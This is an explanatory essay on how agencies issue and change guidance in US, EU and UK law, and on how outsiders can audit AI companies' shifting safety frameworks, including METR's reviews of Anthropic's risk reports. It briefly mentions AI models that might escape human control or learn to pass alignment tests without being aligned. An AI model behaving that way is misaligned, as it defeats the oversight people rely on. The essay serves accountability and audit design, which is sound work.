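The FDA publishes many guidance documents as drafts and invites comments, but has sometimes left them as drafts indefinitely, usually because it lacked the staff to deal with the comments. Firms follow the drafts anyway, since they are the best evidence of what the agency wants. Firms cannot easily tell whether a draft is unfinished because the agency lacks time or because its officials disagree. The Administrative Conference recommended that an agency in this position either say which drafts reflect its current thinking or set a date by which it will adopt or withdraw each one.

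Parrillo concluded that agencies should choose their procedure for issuing guidance document by document, or at most agency by agency, and that requiring comments on nearly all guidance across the government would be "rash". His evidence supports this, but it comes mostly from people who want to know what the agency thinks so that they can comply. The people a rule protects are in a different position, because when guidance promises a firm lenient treatment, the firm will follow it and nobody will be there to ask for stricter treatment. Parrillo accepted this, and thought that when agencies write or change guidance that loosens a rule, they should seek the views of the people the rule protects, because few of them could take part in individual cases later.

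### When American courts will hear a challenge

A court will review an agency's action only if it is final. Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an action is final if it completes the agency's decision-making and either determines rights or obligations or has legal consequences. Guidance often meets the first condition but not the second. A firm that wants to challenge the guidance then has to wait until the agency applies it to the firm. Waiting has an advantage because, as the Congressional Research Service explains, an agency that relies on a policy statement in a case must defend the policy as if it had never published the statement. But a firm that needs a permit may not be able to wait.

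The leading exception is *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), decided by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The Clean Air Act requires large polluters to hold permits, which state authorities issue and the EPA can veto. A regulation required states to add regular monitoring to a permit if the underlying pollution standard did not require any (D.C. Circuit, 2000). In 1998 the EPA issued guidance telling states to go further and replace existing monitoring that they found inadequate. Power companies and industry groups sued. The EPA pointed to the guidance's closing paragraph, which said that the document was only guidance and not a final action.

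The court treated the paragraph as boilerplate and struck the guidance down. Holland & Knight's *Second Quarter 2000* (2000) reported that the court looked at how the agency uses a document. If the agency bases enforcement on it, or leads companies and state authorities to believe that permits will be invalid unless they comply, the document is binding for practical purposes and must go through notice and comment. The judges saw a familiar pattern in which an agency writes a vague regulation and then explains it in one memo after another, until "Law is made, without notice and comment, without public participation".

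Mining companies lost a similar case in 2014. In a guidance document, the EPA had told its staff to recommend certain limits in water pollution permits for mines. The D.C. Circuit would not review the document because state authorities were free to ignore it and the EPA could not base an enforcement case on it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the court also noted that the EPA had said throughout the document that it imposed no requirements. The distinction is reasonable in law, but a mining company that needed a permit would have felt much the same pressure as the power companies did.

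Courts and scholars have described the line between the two cases as "enshrouded in considerable smog". Judges mostly look at the wording, such as whether the agency wrote "must" or "may". Parrillo could find only one appeals court decision that clearly relied solely on how rigidly officials applied a document. A former head of civil enforcement at the EPA told him that the agency's lawyers know to add a disclaimer, which will "usually satisfy a court". An agency can therefore protect its guidance from challenge by choosing its words carefully, while firms follow the guidance as closely as before.

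### Changing an interpretation

For a while, courts gave outsiders some protection against sudden changes in how agencies interpreted their rules. Under a doctrine the D.C. Circuit adopted in 1997, an agency that had settled on a definitive reading of its own regulation could not significantly change that reading without notice and comment.

In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court ended the doctrine that an agency must invite public comments before significantly changing a definitive interpretation of its own regulation. The Department of Labor had advised in 2006 that typical mortgage-loan officers were exempt from overtime pay. Without inviting comments, it withdrew that advice in 2010 and said they were not exempt. The Court unanimously sided with the department. It reasoned that Congress had exempted interpretive rules from notice and comment and that courts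 cannot add procedures Congress left out, so an agency that may issue an interpretation without comments may also replace it without them.

Justice Sotomayor pointed out that courts can still apply the *Fox* test to a change, and that Congress sometimes protects people who relied on an agency's advice. Under wage law, an employer that followed the 2006 letter in good faith does not owe back pay for the time it was in force. This is a good solution because it lets the agency correct itself without making firms pay for having followed its advice. But firms have this protection only where Congress has written it into a statute, and the loan officers still go without overtime pay for that period.

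The Court also limited agencies in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), which overruled the *Chevron* doctrine by six votes to three. Under that doctrine, which dated from 1984, courts accepted any reasonable agency reading of an unclear statute, so an agency could adopt one reading under one president and another under the next, and win in court both times. Judges now decide the single best meaning of a statute themselves. They may still give weight to the agency's view, but it counts for more if the agency formed it soon after Congress passed the law and has kept to it since.

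*Loper Bright* has a limited effect on guidance because courts rarely gave guidance *Chevron* deference. Policy statements about whom an agency will pursue do not interpret a statute, so the decision hardly affects them. Congress also often deliberately leaves a choice to the agency, for instance by telling it to set "appropriate" limits, and the agency can then still change its policy if it gives good reasons. Interpretations of an agency's own regulations, like the one in *Mortgage Bankers*, fall under the separate test in *Kisor*. A court can announce the best reading of a statute only once somebody brings a case it will hear, and until then most firms follow the agency's latest document.

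*Loper Bright* has also given agencies a new reason to change their rules. In an October 2025 memo, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies to consider a regulation unlawful if it does not rest on the statute's single best meaning, according to *Trump Regulatory Policy* (2025), a list on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog Notice & Comment. The Court gave judges the job of deciding that meaning, but an agency that wants to repeal a rule now decides it first.

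### Which rules on guidance are in force

Since 2007 the White House has also tried to control guidance through its own rules. OMB's *Final Bulletin for Agency Good Guidance Practices* (2007) requires a senior official to approve each significant guidance document, meaning one with a large economic effect or some other major consequence. Staff should not depart from these documents without a good reason and a supervisor's agreement. Agencies must avoid words like "shall" and "must" unless describing a legal requirement. They must also let the public request changes online and name an office to handle complaints that officials are treating guidance as binding. For guidance with an economic effect of $100 million a year or more, they must normally publish a draft, take comments and answer them.

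The bulletin's main weakness is enforcement. An agency has to reply to comments only on the most costly guidance documents, and nobody can sue over a breach of the bulletin. Complaints go to an office within the agency that wrote the guidance. Presidents have since changed the surrounding rules several times.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 2007 | President Bush puts significant guidance under White House review, and OMB issues the bulletin |
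| January 2009 | President Obama revokes Bush's order but keeps the bulletin |
| October 2019 | President Trump orders public databases, a right to petition, and comments on all significant guidance, with exceptions for good cause |
| January 2021 | President Biden revokes Trump's order |
| July 2021 | Attorney General Merrick Garland loosens the Justice Department's own limits on guidance |
| January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's revocation |
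| February 2025 | Attorney General Pamela Bondi rescinds Garland's memo |
| March 2025 | OMB counts costly guidance towards the government's limit on new regulation |

It is hard to tell whether the 2019 order is in force again. Trump revoked the Biden order that had revoked it (Federal Register, 2025), but he did not say that the 2019 order was reinstated. Notice & Comment describes the change only as revoking the revocation. When Congress repeals a statute that repealed an earlier one, the earlier one is not revived unless Congress says so, but that rule does not cover executive orders. The best evidence is *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192*, which a senior OMB official issued two months after Trump's order (Clark, 2025). It borrows a definition from the 2019 order as it stood "when that order was in effect" and still cites the 2007 bulletin. The bulletin therefore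 seems to apply and the 2019 order seems not to, but a firm that wants to petition against a guidance document should not have to infer this from a phrase in another document.

The Justice Department's position is no clearer. Bondi's one-page memo, *Reinstating the Prohibition on Improper Guidance Documents* (2025), condemns guidance that purports to affect people's rights without proper rulemaking. Burba and Mathur (2025), in *DOJ's Shifting View of Guidance Documents*, read it as reviving the substance of two memos from Trump's first term. But under Biden the department had loosened its limits on guidance by regulation. Two staff members of the Pacific Legal Foundation, which campaigns against regulation, wrote in the Washington Examiner's *Backdoor rulemaking* (2026) that this rule remained in effect. The memo and the regulation can coexist, since the regulation only removed limits and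 a memo can put some back. But the memo is itself guidance, and under a footnote in it, nobody can enforce it.

Clark's memo could also discourage agencies from correcting their guidance. Under a January 2025 order, an agency must find ten existing rules to eliminate for each new one. The memo counts significant guidance that imposes costs as a new rule, including changes to existing documents. An agency that tightens a document may therefore have to find ten things to repeal, while one that loosens it earns credit. This gives agencies a good reason to leave a document alone when it turns out to be too lax, or to issue no guidance at all, as Parrillo feared.

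*What a Trump Admin. Review of Civil Rights Guidance May Mean* (Walsh, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Education and Justice departments declared that seven civil rights guidance documents "are no longer enforceable". The wording is odd because guidance was never enforceable. Schools must still obey the civil rights statutes, and students can still sue under them, but the departments will probably read those statutes differently when a student complains.

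Congress is considering two modest reforms. The Guidance Out Of Darkness Act would make agencies post all their guidance in one place. The House passed a version in 2025, and a Senate committee planned to vote on another in August 2026, according to *Committee sets vote on regulations, permitting bills* (Quiñones, 2026). A central site would help outsiders a good deal, since the Pacific Legal Foundation puts the total at well over 100,000 documents. The Guidance Clarity Act (Congress, *H. R. 2409*, 2026), which a House committee reported in March 2026, would require agencies to state on their guidance that it does not bind the public or the agency. That may backfire, because firms already know that guidance isn't binding and follow it anyway, and a standard disclaimer would mainly help the agency persuade a court that there is nothing to challenge.

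### The indirect route in Europe

The EU treaties let people ask the EU's courts to annul the acts of EU institutions, but not their recommendations or opinions. Recommendations can still affect how national courts decide cases. In *Grimaldi* (1989), a migrant worker in Belgium wanted compensation for a hand condition that was not on the Belgian list of occupational diseases. European Commission recommendations had asked governments to recognise more diseases. The Court of Justice held that the recommendations gave him no rights, but that national courts had to take them into consideration, especially when interpreting national law that implements them.

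Belgium later asked the EU courts to annul a 2014 Commission recommendation on protecting people who gamble online, arguing that the Commission had no power to harmonise gambling rules. In *Belgium v Commission* (2018), the Court refused to hear the case. It would review a recommendation only if the Commission had really meant it to bind, which it judged mainly from the wording and context. The Commission had written this one in optional terms. The result is a little unfair to governments, because under *Grimaldi* their own judges must take a recommendation into account, yet governments cannot ask for its annulment.

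The Court left open an indirect route, which the French banking federation used in *FBF v ACPR* (2021). The European Banking Authority had issued guidelines on how banks should design and monitor their retail products. National supervisors had to comply or explain why they would not, and the French supervisor, the ACPR, published a notice that it complied. The federation could not challenge the guidelines directly, so it challenged the notice before France's highest administrative court, arguing that the European authority had exceeded its powers. That court then asked the Court of Justice whether the guidelines were valid.

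The Court confirmed that nobody could seek annulment of the guidelines, because they were not binding, but held that it could examine their validity when a national court asked. It also held that an agency must stay strictly within the powers the legislature gave it, even when it writes soft law. It found that the Banking Authority had stayed within its powers, and the banks lost.

This route depends on a national court being willing to hear the case. The Court held that EU law does not oblige national courts to hear such challenges, and French courts had only recently begun to review soft law. The route is also slow, which is a problem when a rule keeps changing. The guidelines applied from January 2017, and the Court answered in July 2021. A regulator that revises its guidelines every year or two could have replaced them twice in that time.

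### British courts and misleading policies

British courts will review a policy directly, whether or not it has legal force, but only to see whether it would lead people to break the law. In *R (A) v Home Secretary* (2021), a convicted sex offender challenged the guidance under which police tell parents about people who may endanger their children, arguing that it did not make clear enough that the police should usually consult the offender first. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected his case.

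Lord Sales and Lord Burnett described three ways in which a policy can be unlawful. It may misstate the law so that someone who follows it will break a legal duty. The authority may fail in a duty to explain the law accurately. Or the policy may claim to give a full account of the law but leave out something important. Otherwise a policy need not be complete, and judges should not strike it down merely because some officials might misapply it.

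This test is narrow but easy to use. An outsider needs only the text of the policy and the law, with no enforcement action or proof that the policy binds anyone, so a court can decide the case while the policy is still in force. If British ministers had written in official guidance that the lockdown regulations limited exercise to one outing a day, the guidance would probably have failed the first test. Complaints that a new policy is unwise, or that it changed without warning, need other grounds, such as irrationality or a broken promise.

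### The EU's code and guidelines for AI models

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, and two soft-law texts from July 2025 explain those duties. The Code of Practice, written by thirteen independent experts with contributions from about a thousand participants, describes how a company can comply. The European Commission's guidelines explain which models and companies the duties cover.

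Neither text is binding. A company that signs the Code can rely on it to show compliance until Europe's standards bodies produce formal standards, while other companies must show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused, complaining that the Code went beyond the Act.

Companies can legally refuse to sign the Code, but the Commission said in its guidelines that those that did could expect more requests for information, while for signatories it would focus on checking whether they kept to the Code. When setting a fine, it can also count a company's commitments under the Code in the company's favour. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine both signatories and non-signatories up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By Parrillo's reckoning, the pressure to sign is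 substantial, but it would be stronger if companies needed permission to release a model.

The safety chapter applies to the most capable models, and it is stricter than California's SB 53 about changes to a company's framework. Signatories must keep the framework up to date with the state of the art. Every update needs a version number, a date and a change log that explains how and why the text changed. Once the model is on the market, signatories must assess the framework at least every twelve months, and sooner if they have reason to think it has become inadequate or they have not followed it. They must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, an unredacted copy of each update within five business days.

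A company that weakened its framework the day before a release would have to explain itself to the AI Office, which can judge whether the new version is good enough, a job that nobody has under SB 53. But the AI Office does not approve updates beforehand and could learn of one several days after the release. The public may also learn less than in California, because signatories need to publish only a summary of the framework, and only where that helps to deal with the risks.

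The Act is vaguer about how the Code can change. The AI Office has to "encourage and facilitate" its review and adaptation, particularly as standards emerge, but the Act does not require a notice period or answers to comments. The Office may invite companies to take part, and civil society groups may support the work. The first version went through three public drafts, but the Act does not guarantee the same for the next one. It also does not specify whether a company that signed the first version has to sign a revised one. The Commission can change its guidelines on its own whenever it thinks this is necessary.

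Under the Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies somebody else's model counts as the provider of a new one if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. A firm that uses a fifth therefore has no duties as a provider today. If the Commission lowered the limit to a tenth, that firm would have to document its model and adopt a copyright policy, even though the Act had not changed. Under *Belgium v Commission*, it could not ask for the annulment of the new guidelines.

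The firm could wait for the Commission to act against it and then challenge that decision. The EU's judges decide for themselves what the Act means and can cancel or reduce a fine. The firm could also argue that, for work done under the old limit, the Commission must follow its own published guidelines. Most small firms would presumably comply rather than take that chance. The banks' route would be harder to use because it began with a national supervisor's decision, whereas only the Commission enforces these duties.

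The Code is harder still to challenge, because independent experts wrote it, not an EU institution. The Commission found it adequate in August 2025, but in an opinion, which the treaties also exclude from annulment. A court may therefore never hear Meta's claim that the Code exceeds the Act. However, in *James Elliott* (2016), the Court of Justice agreed to interpret a technical standard written by a private body, because the Commission had requested the standard and EU law gave it legal effects. A national court could ask the Court of Justice to treat the Code in the same way, though the Code's effects are weaker.

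People who think either text is too lenient have the poorest prospects of challenging it. Writers' groups, for example, criticised the Code's copyright chapter as too weak. They could sue an AI company under copyright law in a national court and hope that the judge refers a question to the EU Court of Justice. Businesses that build on an AI company's models can complain to the AI Office that the company has broken the Act, but the Act sets no deadline for a reply. Any EU resident can also complain to the European Ombudsman, who can investigate the Commission and criticise it publicly but cannot cancel its guidelines.

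## Auditing against rules that keep changing

Unlike a court, which usually judges one decision under one version of a rule, an auditor has to judge a firm's conduct over a year or more, during which the rule may have changed several times. Halfway through 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) was already the sixth version to apply that year. Anyone checking whether the company followed its policy in 2026 has to establish which version applied on which day.

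### Three kinds of audit

An auditor could check three separate things. A compliance audit compares what a firm did with the rules in force at the time. A yardstick audit scores the firm against outside criteria that stay the same from year to year. A change audit establishes what the firm added to or removed from its rules, when and why it did so, and what it gained.

Suppose a firm makes ten commitments in its first safety framework and keeps all ten. In the next version it drops three and stops doing what they required, but it keeps the other seven.

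| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments in force | 10 | 7 |
| Commitments kept | 10 | 7 |
| Compliance with the text in force | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| Score on the original ten | 100 percent | 70 percent |

Both figures for the second version are correct. The firm did everything it promised, and it also does less than it used to.

A firm's compliance rate can rise when it weakens its rules. If a firm breaks one of its ten commitments, its compliance rate is 90 percent. If it then deletes that commitment, the rate rises to 100 percent, nine out of nine, without any change in its behaviour.

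The score of 70 percent can also mislead. If the three commitments were to run tests that no longer worked, and the firm now runs better ones that are not on the old list, it would still lose 30 points. Of the three types of audit, only a change audit would examine why the firm dropped the tests.

When a rule changes partway through the year, an auditor also has to apply each version to the period when it was in force. Suppose a firm's rules required an outside test of every new model, the firm released an untested model on June 20, and it removed the requirement on July 1. An auditor who checks the whole year against the December text will miss the violation. To catch it, the auditor needs dated versions of the rule and dated records of what the firm did. A public archive can supply the versions, but the records normally have to come from the firm.

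### What Anthropic's policy provides

Under Anthropic's policy, the company commissions an outside compliance audit roughly once a year to check whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments. The audit covers procedure and "not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer might confirm that a Risk Report came out on time and reached the board without asking whether its conclusions were sound. The policy does not oblige Anthropic to publish the findings, so outsiders may never see them.

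The policy also gives the job of interpreting it to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying it out. A reviewer who interprets a sentence differently would have to overrule the person whose work they are reviewing.

The external review of Risk Reports is more thorough. Reviewers get a nearly unredacted version and have 30 days to comment publicly. They assess whether the report contains enough information, how good its reasoning is, where they disagree with it, and how Anthropic could reduce the risks further. They also assess the redactions in the public version. They must keep confidential information secret but can otherwise criticise the report and how Anthropic treated them.

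Anthropic wants reviewers who know how tests of dangerous abilities can mislead, have no financial interest in the company, and do not depend entirely on similar companies for their income. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had to approve the choice of reviewers.

These are good terms, but Anthropic has to follow them only in some cases. A full review is required when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would need. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each decide that the public version leaves out such information. The Trust can also ask for a review at any other time. Reviewers receive the report after the chief executive and the officer have approved it, so they comment on a decision the company has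 already made. Anthropic calls the practice an experiment and points out that no established organisations or procedures exist for it.

The policy also requires Anthropic to partly audit its own changes. When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic has to keep to that description or disclose any noteworthy departure, usually in a later report. It also has to report changes to its Roadmap and any goals it missed. These requirements cover changes in practice, which a redline of the policy would not show.

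### What METR's reviews found

Anthropic has turned to METR for several reviews. METR used to avoid the word "audit". In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it asked people not to think of it as having audited GPT-4 or Claude. METR had done that work under a non-disclosure agreement and regarded it as informal pilots or research collaboration that provided no meaningful oversight.

METR's reviews in 2026 were more probing. In March, METR (2026) examined the five redactions in Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. It thought disclosing the passages would have done Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk. It also noted that one passage withheld as intellectual property was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. This kind of check is useful because readers cannot tell from a blacked-out passage whether the stated reason for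 the redaction is true.

Two months later, METR (2026) reviewed the February Risk Report's section on AI that automates research. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, but did not think the report supported it. The report's evidence included a staff survey about using the model, which METR found too small and too crude to show much, and in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but was persuaded by evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

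The report under review then changed. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version, so it published one review of the report it had received and another that anticipated the revision. It advised readers to use the original. That was the right advice, because readers who saw only the improved report and its matching review would not learn how weak the first version was.

The February report also relied on evidence that Anthropic had not published, and METR did not review whether leaving it out was appropriate. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose each redaction in a public report. But evidence that never went into the report is not a redaction, so nothing shows readers that it was left out.

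In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions while the company checked the text. Still, a reviewer who knows that the company can veto a review may write more gently from the start, and outsiders could not tell.

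### Access like an employee's

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) describes a different arrangement. Anthropic gave a METR team access to the company much like an employee's, and METR publishes its conclusions. Anthropic did this because it wanted to be publicly accountable for its decisions but thought it could not publish everything relevant to them, since some of it would help malicious actors or competitors.

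*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic gave up its veto but can still require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

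Anthropic compared the arrangement to the way regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The access is comparable, but bank examiners work for a government agency that can order a bank to change what it does. METR is there by invitation and can only publish its findings.

The first results came out on November 5. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

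METR also described Anthropic's rights more broadly than Anthropic had, as covering any non-public information in the post. This assessment may have had its own terms, or the narrow categories may be wider in practice than they sound. Either way, readers got an independent verdict without most of the grounds for it. That is much better than the company's word alone, but readers must trust METR about as much as they previously had to trust Anthropic.

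On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the August report. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a commentary on METR's findings, Brinsa (2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, its central estimate was a factor of just under two. It thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more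 informative than "less than two".

The public sentence was literally true, so a compliance audit would probably have passed it. Seeing how close the call was required the private figures. The policy version also mattered, because Anthropic had redefined the threshold on July 8, a week before the date METR considered. An auditor who answers "plausibly crossed" should state which definition they used.

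METR's reviews of the August report dealt with misalignment and automated research. Neither was a review of the policy's revisions.

### Scoring companies on fixed criteria

Outsiders can still do a yardstick audit using only what companies publish. Three groups have done so on a large scale, and their methods differ enough to give quite different pictures of the same companies.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. For each criterion a company could get 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent, and firm wording scored higher than phrases like "may consider". Anthropic came first with 34 percent,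 OpenAI second with 33, and Cohere last with 8, and the median was 18. A company that copied the best provision any of the twelve had on each criterion would have scored 54, so much of the shortfall is probably a matter of choice.

The scores measure only the text of the frameworks, so a company that wrote an excellent framework and ignored it would do well, and a careful company that wrote little would do badly. This explains why Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind, 21 percent to 20, while AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also counted things such as safety research, gave Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20.

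The paper acknowledges that the scoring involved a good deal of judgment. One researcher first scored three of the areas and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed everything, and the group discussed the scores until few disagreements were left. They published their reasons for all 780 scores, so anyone can check them. But small gaps between companies mean little. If all the criteria counted equally, moving a company from 50 to 75 on three of them would add more than a point to its total, and Anthropic and OpenAI are only one point apart. The paper also discloses that SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had helped G42 write its framework, which came third.

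Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the last one before the company gave up its promise to pause. They intend to keep their method fixed, so scoring the current version would show the effect of the rewrite. The total could mislead, though, because the four areas count equally. An eight-point gain in governance, where the Trust now has more power, would offset an eight-point loss in risk treatment and leave the total unchanged, even though the company had dropped its best-known promise.

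The second yardstick is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which comes out about twice a year. The summer edition covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators of their conduct as well as their documents. Seven experts read the evidence and gave each company letter grades in six areas, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute then averaged the grades. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

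The reviewers were particularly critical of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or cancelling pledges to pause on their own if they approached a danger line. They called this a "moving goalpost", a criticism also reported in WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). A compliance audit could not have led to that criticism, because a company can't break a pledge it has withdrawn.

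The index is more subjective than the framework scores. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see whether the seven experts roughly agreed or whether a C is the average of a B and a D. The index also rewards agreement with the institute. Its indicators include answering the institute's survey, which five of the nine companies did, and endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. A company can reasonably decline to sign and still manage its risks well.

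The criteria used to grade companies also change somewhat. The Future of Life Institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition of its index and added two, on safety incidents and on military use. Both subjects are important enough that the additions improve the index. But OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C between the two editions, and an outsider cannot tell how much of the fall came from OpenAI's behaviour and how much from the new indicators. The institute could have shown this by publishing a second grade based only on the 35 old indicators.

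*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored companies against a text they had signed. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. The researchers broke these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each in the commitments' own words, and looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024 that each company had met them. OpenAI met 25 of the 30, or 83.3 percent. Apple, which signed a year after most of the others, scored 13.3 percent. The average was 53.3 percent.

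Even with yes-or-no questions, two researchers who scored every company separately agreed on only 363 of the 480 answers (75.6 percent). About half the final answers were yes, so two people answering at random in that proportion would agree about half the time. The researchers' initial agreement was therefore only about halfway between chance and full agreement. They then discussed the rest with their co-authors. They blame the wording for much of the disagreement. For example, one commitment was to "advancing privacy", and it is hard to say what would count as failing to do so.

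A company also scored zero wherever the researchers found no public proof. The average score for protecting model weights was about 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero, though some of them may have good security that they prefer not to describe. But most companies got full marks for watermarking AI-made images and sound, some because they made no such products.

| | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute | Wang and colleagues |
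|---|---|---|---|
| What they judged | The text of 12 safety frameworks | The documents and conduct of 9 companies | Public evidence from 16 companies |
| Criteria | 65, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent | 37 indicators behind six letter grades | 30 yes-or-no questions |
| Result | 8 to 34 percent, median 18 | F to C+ | 13.3 to 83.3 percent, average 53.3 |
| Who decided | Two scorers and two checkers | Seven experts using their own weights | Two scorers, with co-authors settling disagreements |

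Anthropic's results were 34 percent, a C+ and 80 percent. Each result is reasonable for what it measures but means little without the criteria behind it. The results are most useful for tracking one company against the same criteria over several years.

### Auditing the changes

Stelling and colleagues mention an example of what a change audit could find. xAI's draft framework set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. The final framework, published in August, did not include those thresholds.

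xAI could answer that a draft binds nobody, which is true. It may also have had good technical reasons to drop the thresholds. But a compliance audit that started with the August text would have nothing to say about this, and a yardstick audit would record only that the framework was vague. An auditor has to put the two texts and the model's results side by side to see that there is something to explain.

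Financial auditors routinely audit against rules that change. An American company that chooses to change an accounting method has to justify the new one as preferable. It normally also has to restate earlier years under the new method so that investors can compare results on the same basis. The auditor checks the change and draws attention to it if the effect is material. For companies with listed shares, the auditor also has to write a letter on whether the new method is preferable in the company's circumstances. These requirements make it hard for a company to use a change of method to make a bad year look good.

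An auditor could treat the firm with ten commitments in much the same way:

1. Compare the two versions and list every commitment that the firm dropped, loosened, tightened or added.
2. Find the dated internal records that show who proposed each change and what the firm knew about its models at the time.
3. Check the firm's present conduct against the old text as well as the new one.
4. Publish both results, 100 percent and 70 percent, with a judgment on whether the firm's stated reasons match the records.

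Anyone with an archive of old versions can do the first step, but the second needs access to the firm. GovAI did much of the first step for version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. METR's team inside Anthropic should be well placed to see the internal records, so it could do a full change audit if both sides agreed.

### Proposals for regular audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most developed plan. It defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of leading developers' safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would need secure access to non-public information. They would assess each company against its own policies, regulations and industry best practice, combining a compliance audit with a yardstick audit.

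The plan has four assurance levels, which show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the highest, the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1, the best current practice, for advanced AI in general, and level 2 soon for the leading companies. Levels 3 and 4 are not feasible yet.

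Their most useful idea for changing rules is that audit findings should expire. An AI company changes its models and software so often that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to list the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. They also suggest that auditors examine governance in depth from time to time, review major events such as releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitor fast-changing software automatically. A rewrite of the safety framework could easily count as a major event. The company would then need a new finding and could no longer cite one made under the old text.

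Governments and companies have so far agreed on much less. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment at the White House to stronger internal controls and independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, 2026). An independent committee of each company's board is to review reports on the controls. President Trump called the pledge "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, so breaking it carries no penalty of its own, unlike breaking a framework under SB 53.

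In its October announcement, which apparently describes the same pledge, Anthropic wrote that companies had promised to work with independent auditors "or evaluators". The difference could matter, because an evaluator may only test what a model can do, while an auditor checks whether the company kept its promises.

Wang and colleagues thought the main flaw of the 2023 pledges was that nobody had arranged to monitor them. They recommended that future commitments be precise, fit the companies that sign them and allow the public to verify them. For example, they suggested that companies publish a report after six months on what they had done. For the new pledge, that report would be due at the end of March 2027.

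### Cost, secrecy, standards and independence

Audits take time from people who could be doing safety work. Anthropic found that even an early collaboration with METR required significant scientific and engineering support from its own staff. Large developers can spare the staff, but small ones might not be able to, and Anthropic's own recommendations for the industry include sparing them unnecessary burdens. Frequent revision adds to the work, since each new version could mean another audit. Auditing only the changes takes less work because most revisions are minor. An auditor who starts from a complete redline can quickly set those aside and concentrate on the few that loosen something important.

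The November redactions showed that secrecy limits what auditors can tell the public. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the public a summary or redacted report and sending the full one to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. That would help most where a regulator has power over the company. A board can also act on a full report, but it has reasons to want the next model released.

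Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, has a more basic objection. She thinks outside groups could usefully verify companies' commitments, but worries that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse" because the science of how AI might escape human control is very young. Companies don't make standard claims that someone could confirm or refute, there are no settled ways to measure the danger, and a model that does well on an alignment test may only have learned to do well on the test. METR's experience supports her. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it.

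This is a strong objection to audits that certify a model as safe. It has less force against compliance and change audits, because an auditor can find out whether a company sent a report to its board, or deleted a threshold a month after its model passed it, without a mature science of AI risk. These audits cannot show that the rules are good enough, but they can be done now.

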